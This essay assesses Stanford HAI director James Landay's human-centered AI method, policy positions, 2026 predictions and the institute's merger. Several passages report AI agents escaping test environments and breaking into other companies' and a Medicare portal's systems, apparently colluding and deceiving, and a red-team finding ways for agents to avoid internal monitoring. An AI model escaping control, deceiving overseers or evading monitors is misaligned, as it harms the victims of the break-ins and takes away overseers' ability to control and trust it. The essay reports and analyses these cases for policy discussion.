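A third prototype was a doorway detector to catch caregivers who steal. It would count a caregiver's money and credit cards on arrival and departure, and stop anyone who left with more. Older people who depend on strangers in their homes have good reason to fear theft. But a group that had objected strongly to surveillance had now designed it for caregivers, who are often badly paid and were not part of the workshop. Participants from one affected group will not necessarily protect another, so a community-centered version would need to include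 caregivers too, perhaps in separate sessions so that they could speak freely.

### Who can refuse?

The workshop partly addresses Alkhatib's complaint that AI researchers ignored people with little power. Over four days, So and colleagues listened to poor, disabled and LGBTQ+ older adults and took their objections seriously. They let participants reject Toilet Buddy outright before asking for improvements. They also worked through an organization the participants already knew, and paid the participants for each session.

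The workshop gives participants much less power over whether the technology gets built. According to So and colleagues, their group was already building voice assistants for older adults and wanted to learn the ethical implications so that it could consider them during development. In the warm-up, participants had to modify Toilet Buddy in ways that "address concerns and amplify benefits". They can say the toilet should not exist, but the exercise then moves on to improving it, and the researchers decide what to do with the answers.

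How much a design like the red button can help depends on where it is used. At home, it could give people control if it actually cuts off the device. In an office, the employer could remove the button or treat frequent use of it as a sign of a bad employee. Workers there would need a contract, a union or a law to protect their right to press it. Alkhatib had no easy remedy either. He wrote that collective action is extremely hard, and his advice to HAI was mostly about its leadership, its funding and whom it listens to.

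Other projects that call themselves participatory have the same weakness. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analyzed 80 research papers and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people about details of a system but did not let them make the main design decisions. Project researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Some used stand-ins, including algorithms, for the people affected.

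Delgado and colleagues suggest judging a project by why it wants participation, what is open to change, who takes part, and how. The Tenderloin sessions do well on how people took part, because participants invented their own changes. Weaker projects only let people choose among options the designers have prepared. The sessions do less well on what was open to change, because the researchers had already chosen the technology.

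The 2023 review is old for this field, and practice may have improved since, but a recent study has much the same limit. *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026) also used imagined futures to study voice assistants with older adults and family caregivers. Nine people took part in eight sessions over four months. Including caregivers addresses part of the problem with the doorway detector. But the study aimed to explore people's views and the values that might affect adoption, so it doesn't show whether participants can change a real product.

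### Does the method produce better systems?

Even if participants had more power, the resulting systems might not work better. In their study, So and colleagues assessed how well the workshop ran and what ideas it produced. They did not compare a finished device that used those ideas with one that ignored them.

Landay's group has run a more rigorous test in health coaching. An earlier system, GPTCoach, was a chatbot based on GPT-4 that held the first conversation of an exercise program. People liked it, but that didn't show that it would get them to exercise more. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) built a full iPhone app around a similar coach called Beebo. It follows a coaching program that Stanford's medical school developed for telephone use. Users set goals and plan their week with Beebo, and a garden on the phone's lock screen grows as they make progress, much as in Landay's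 UbiFit project. Before the trial, four experts tried to provoke unsafe answers, and the team assembled 600 examples to test the safety filters.

The researchers then randomly assigned 54 people to use Bloom or a version with no language model for four weeks. Wearable devices recorded their activity. Both groups became significantly more active, and the number of people who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. The group with the language model showed no clear advantage in activity, although its members spent more than five times as long in the app.

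Beebo did seem to change how people thought about exercise. Users reported that they enjoyed it more, believed more strongly that their activity was good for them, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Their plans were also more varied. Jörke and colleagues suggest that these attitudes may help people keep exercising long term, but the four-week study was too short to confirm this. They also warn that users may become attached to a coach like this or rely on it too much.

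The study was small and was not designed to settle whether one version was better, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also had no group without an app, so some of the increase in both groups may have come from joining a study. Still, the comparison was more demanding than most earlier research, which Jörke and colleagues say assumed language models were effective and did not test them against older approaches. Without the second group, Bloom would have looked like a clear success for AI coaching, because its users did exercise more.

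Bloom is good evidence for careful evaluation at the user level. It provides little evidence about Landay's other two levels, because the team left out social features and measured only the people who used the app. A community-level study might have included users' families, or the human coaches whose program Beebo follows. A society-level study might have examined what happens to those coaches' jobs if health insurers start paying for an app. The trial compared versions of the app with and without a language model, both from the same design team, so it can't show whether human-centered design leads to better results than ordinary design.

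In his May 2025 talk at MBZUAI, Landay said that "designing for these levels is hard" and considered the method to be at an early stage. The evidence from his group fits that view. The workshop brings out concerns that a design team might miss, and the Bloom trial shows that the group is willing to publish a disappointing result about AI.

The sensing office would be a good place to test the whole method. Two teams could receive the same brief and budget, but only one would run the workshop first, with office workers, cleaners and couriers as well as managers. Researchers could then measure stress in both offices, count how many people turned the sensors off, and ask whether anyone had suffered for doing so. They should include a third office with wooden furniture, a window and no sensors, because existing evidence suggests that it would be difficult to improve on.

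## What do Landay and his institute say about risk, law and public policy?

In Stanford HAI's *What Davos Said About AI This Year* (2026), Landay said that AI needs three things to benefit society, and that none of them is enough alone. The first is human-centered design. The second is ethics education and professional norms for the people who build AI. The third is government regulation, policy and law, which he said are needed because "some actors will cut corners or cheat".

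Landay told McKinsey that Stanford, following Harvard's example, now puts ethics lessons into many of its courses instead of requiring one ethics course at the end. Stanford can make that change itself, but on law, he and his institute can only try to persuade governments.

### Who should pay for harm?

Landay gave the McKinsey interview no later than January 4, 2025, when he linked to it on Bluesky. In it he said some harm will happen because somebody "either had bad intentions or simply made a major mistake", and that doing something bad with AI should have consequences. He hopes this will deter people with bad intentions and make companies more careful. He did not say who should face the consequences when a customer does harm with a company's model.

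In 2026, AI agents did harm that nobody had asked for, which made the question harder. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* describes how OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) discloses four break-ins by its Claude models during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. These cases belong with Landay's "major mistakes". A law aimed only at people who misuse AI would not cover them, so developers would also have to be liable for careless testing.

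Victims also need to know that something has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Stanford HAI and two other Stanford centers had already asked for policies that require or encourage companies to report harmful AI behavior, in *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the US government. The Food and Drug Administration already runs a comparable reporting system. Such a policy would not have stopped the breach, but it might have shortened the delay if it covered victims abroad.

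Liability can also discourage openness. In The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024), Landay said that companies probably won't reveal their training data. They consider it proprietary, and secrecy protects them from claims that they used other people's work illegally. Heavier penalties would give them another reason not to disclose it, unless the law required them to.

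### Nuclear war and AGI

Landay has worried much less about superhuman AI than about harm that is already happening. Telecomlive's *Real AI threats are disinformation, bias, and lack of transparency*, an undated repost from the Economic Times, says he is not worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Stanford HAI's *Design, Human-Computer Interaction* lists a July 2024 San Francisco Examiner interview with him headlined "Why This Stanford Expert Isn't Worried About AI Starting A Nuclear War". He thought such catastrophes were unlikely without major scientific breakthroughs.

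But AI could contribute to a nuclear war without any breakthrough. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that AI in early-warning systems might give leaders more time to decide, but might also report an attack that isn't happening. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A fairly ordinary AI system could make the same kind of error, and the officer on duty might believe it.

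Landay's own field includes the problem of whether an officer can question what a machine reports. In an opinion piece for Stanford's student newspaper, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) argues that HAI's principles need the most careful attention in war, where mistakes kill. Landay's three levels would support this, because an early-warning system affects everyone within range of the missiles, even though they will never use it.

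Nothing in 2026 tested the nuclear claim directly, but the break-ins bear on Landay's choice of what to worry about. Bias and disinformation are still problems, but AI escaping its developers' control has also become a present harm, and it did not require an AI better than people at everything.

### How good were his predictions for 2026?

*Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025) collected forecasts from Stanford faculty in December 2025. Landay's "biggest prediction" was that there would be no AGI in 2026. He didn't define AGI, so the prediction is hard to judge. AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which would prove him wrong if the test for AGI is solving famous problems in mathematics. But Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real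 work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. If AGI has to be able to replace an ordinary colleague, Landay's prediction still held in early December 2026.

He also predicted "asymptoting", or leveling off. He thought very large models had roughly run out of good data and expected developers to work more on smaller, better datasets. The models' abilities did not level off. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

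Landay's prediction about business was more accurate. He expected more companies to say that AI had not made them more productive, except in areas such as programming and call centers. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. The evidence is mixed even for programming. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

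Landay called the investment in data centers "a very speculative bubble". An index of chip stocks then lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026). The fall fits his view but doesn't prove that the spending was a mistake.

At Davos in January 2026, Landay was cautious about independent agents that would negotiate over information and money across the open internet. He wanted more research and infrastructure first, especially where personal or financial data is involved. Companies have not waited for that work, and on December 2 OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can send email and make purchases through a user's accounts. Each Dot works for one person, so Dots fall short of the agent economy Landay described, but they already involve the personal and financial data he was worried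 about.

### Should AI models be open?

Landay objects to a few large corporations controlling the leading models. He told McKinsey that academics lack the computing power to build models big enough to find out how they work, while society is starting to depend on them. In Stanford HAI's May 2026 interview *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era*, he called for open data, code and models. He said people can't tell whether an AI system is "safe or harmful" if they don't know what is in it.

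He also sees open models as an answer to "AI sovereignty", the wish of many countries to depend less on American companies. He had predicted that AI sovereignty would gain support in 2026, and he heard a lot about it at Davos. Landay suggested that countries could develop open models together, so that no single company or country controls them, whereas many people at Davos assumed that a sovereign country must build its own model. HAI has signed a memorandum of understanding with two Swiss universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, to work on joint development of open models.

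In its March 2025 submission, HAI argues that open models allow researchers to adapt a model to a particular use, reproduce other people's results and look for risks, and allow startups to compete without training a model from scratch. It also argues that American restrictions on open models would do little to slow China, whose developers were already releasing strong ones such as DeepSeek, and would leave more of the world dependent on Chinese models.

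The main worry about open models is that they spread dangerous abilities. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. This matters more as models improve. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of only $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. OpenAI can restrict who uses these models and for what, but nobody will be able to restrict an open model that reaches the same level. The best open models are some months behind.

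HAI accepts that misuse is a risk. Its submission asks for research on secure ways to share models, better tracking and "targeted safeguards". It prefers these to "rigid liability frameworks", which it considers impractical for open developers. The institute's position is hard to reconcile with Landay's view that harm should carry a cost, because if a criminal downloads an open model and disappears, the developer may be the only party the victim can find.

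Outsiders can also check a model without everyone getting a copy. In October 2026 METR, an evaluation group, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing the system with deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. In its submission, HAI asks for legal protection for independent safety research, which would make it easier for others to do such work without a company's permission. Such testing would address much of Landay's concern about safety. But academics would still be unable to retrain a model, and countries would still depend on their suppliers, so those are the better reasons for full openness.

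### How HAI tries to influence policy

HAI teaches policymakers about AI, most visibly through its Congressional Boot Camp. In 2024 Landay called it a success that the institute had brought congressional staff from across the political spectrum to Stanford. HAI also publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field that gives officials and journalists shared figures to use in debates.

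Stanford HAI's scholars write policy papers and answer formal requests from governments. The summary page *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025) also lists more recent work. In August 2026, one paper proposed a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy AI agents, since the interests of an agent's user and its maker may conflict. In September, HAI's Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan of UC Berkeley advised California on carrying out its transparency law for advanced AI. In October, sixteen scholars answered the Food and Drug Administration's questions about medical devices that use generative AI.

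Landay himself signed the response of December 26, 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, along with seven colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025) argues that companies now have far more computing power than universities, and that commercial value will therefore have too much influence over what researchers study. By the AI Index's count, industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. The signers made two recommendations:

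- **Fund "team science".** Scientists, computer scientists and software engineers would work side by side in dedicated labs, modeled on the national laboratories. A consortium of universities, government and companies would share data, computing power, staff and open models.
- **Support open research.** Federal money for AI development should come with a requirement to make software and datasets openly available.

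The signers also hope that such labs would keep more AI researchers in universities, where they can train the next generation.

The response contains little of Landay's design method. Its proposed teams don't explicitly include ethicists, designers or members of affected communities, and it does not call for government funding to study a project's effects on society before the work begins. Such a condition would have fitted easily beside the one on open software. When Landay himself described team science the following May, he at least added designers.

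McKenzie (2026) reports in *Science Community Weighs in on Federal Plans to Accelerate US Innovation* that the White House office received more than 12,000 comments in all. Many scientific societies and research institutions asked for more stable funding and fewer regulatory hurdles.

### Has any of this changed a law?

HAI's longest campaign is for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics and others outside the big companies access to computing power and data. The institute was among the first to call for a national research cloud and published a blueprint for one in 2021. In 2024 The Stanford Daily listed the passage of a bill to create NAIRR among HAI's successes, and Landay said the institute had been a driving force behind it.

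That description is too generous. A defense act that became law in January 2021 set up a task force to plan the resource, and the task force published its plan two years later. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024. But neither the law nor the pilot gave NAIRR a permanent legal basis or a full budget, and in the December 2025 response Landay and his colleagues were still asking the government for both. HAI probably helped put the idea on the agenda, though the claim that it drove the bill is Landay's own.

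California offers much clearer evidence of HAI's influence on policy than a count of boot camp graduates does. Fei-Fei Li, HAI's founding director, co-led the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) at the governor's request. It recommended greater transparency from developers and a system for reporting incidents. State senator Scott Wiener then added transparency requirements to a bill he had already introduced, and the governor signed it that September. Li's co-leaders came from Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, so HAI can't take all the credit.

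### The 2026 merger

On May 4, 2026, Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science and made Landay director of the combined institute. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) says HAI brought a network of more than 400 scholars and had given out $60 million in grants since its founding. Stanford Data Science brought fellowships, research centers and Marlowe, which Stanford University's *Human-Centered AI at Stanford* describes as a $30 million supercomputer. Li became an adviser to Stanford's president and co-chairs HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former Stanford president.

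Landay explained the merger by saying that HAI's founders had not known how fast AI would change life, and that the time left to shape it for the public good had become "much, much shorter". Universities would need teams of 20 to 30 people, including professional engineers and program managers, while a traditional lab has about five.

This doesn't necessarily contradict his forecast of no AGI, because a technology can spread through society quickly without matching people at everything. But it does create a problem for his method, which is slow. Landay's group spent four months adapting one workshop for a senior center. Larger teams and a supercomputer can speed up data analysis, but not the work of earning trust from people who have reason to be suspicious. Landay says the merged institute will develop tools for community- and society-centered design. These would have to save time without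 reducing the public's role to answering a survey.

Sixty million dollars over seven years is also a modest sum. It comes to less than $9 million a year, while private investors put $150.8 billion into American AI in 2024. HAI can't compete with companies at building the largest models, so its influence depends on whether others adopt its research and standards and hire its graduates.

### Can AI be slowed down?

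The institute doesn't have a single view on the most urgent risks. In September 2026, HAI held a panel on whether AI can be slowed down. Landay was not on it. Russell Wald, the executive director, opened with the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents appeared to collude, act deceptively and sacrifice themselves for the task.

Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, said that researchers already knew about models that exploit shortcuts to reach a goal, but that the scale was new, with hundreds of agents working together over an extended period. Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist, said that interacting models may behave in ways that no single model does, and suggested that understanding them may take a "new physics of agents". Reich, a political scientist, was less concerned about the coordination than about what looked like deliberate deception. He saw "genuine cause for concern", given how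 little science there is to explain what the models do.

The panel's proposals included independent testing, safety-first design, public oversight and much more money for research on how AI behaves. HAI's article on the discussion says that competition between companies, and between the US and China, makes a simple pause increasingly hard to imagine. Eighteen months earlier, HAI had cited competition with China in arguing against broad restrictions on open models. Both points may be true, but by telling Washington to stay ahead of China, HAI adds a little to the pressure that makes slowing down difficult.

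### Does industry money compromise HAI?

Landay told The Stanford Daily that companies in HAI's affiliates program learn the institute's point of view "while they also help fund research at Stanford". Donors pay for professorships, fellowships and grants. In 2024, six teams shared $3 million in Hoffman-Yee grants, named after the LinkedIn co-founder and AI investor Reid Hoffman and his wife, Michelle Yee. There are also personal ties to the industry. Hennessy became chair of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2018. HAI did not mention this when it announced his new role. Li co-founded an AI company, World Labs. Alkhatib's complaint about leaders with a stake in AI's spread still has some merit.

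HAI's policy positions partly match the industry's interests. Many companies would welcome its opposition to broad restrictions and rigid liability, but they have less reason to like its support for mandatory transparency, incident reports, legal protection for outside testers and a public alternative to their computing power.

Funders can also influence which questions researchers study, which is harder to see in a list of positions. Landay says HAI's internal grants depend only on work across departments, so a sponsor's wishes have no formal role in them. He also points out that HAI's researchers publish their work, so critics can examine it. Publication helps people find errors in a study, but it can't reveal a study that nobody proposed for fear of upsetting a funder.

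In its March 2025 submission, HAI itself warned that universities would come to rely on private funding, which "often prioritizes short-term applications over foundational innovation". If that is true of universities, it also applies to HAI's corporate funding. The public funding HAI asks for would reduce the problem. Until that arrives, HAI could publish how much each company gives and which projects the money supports.
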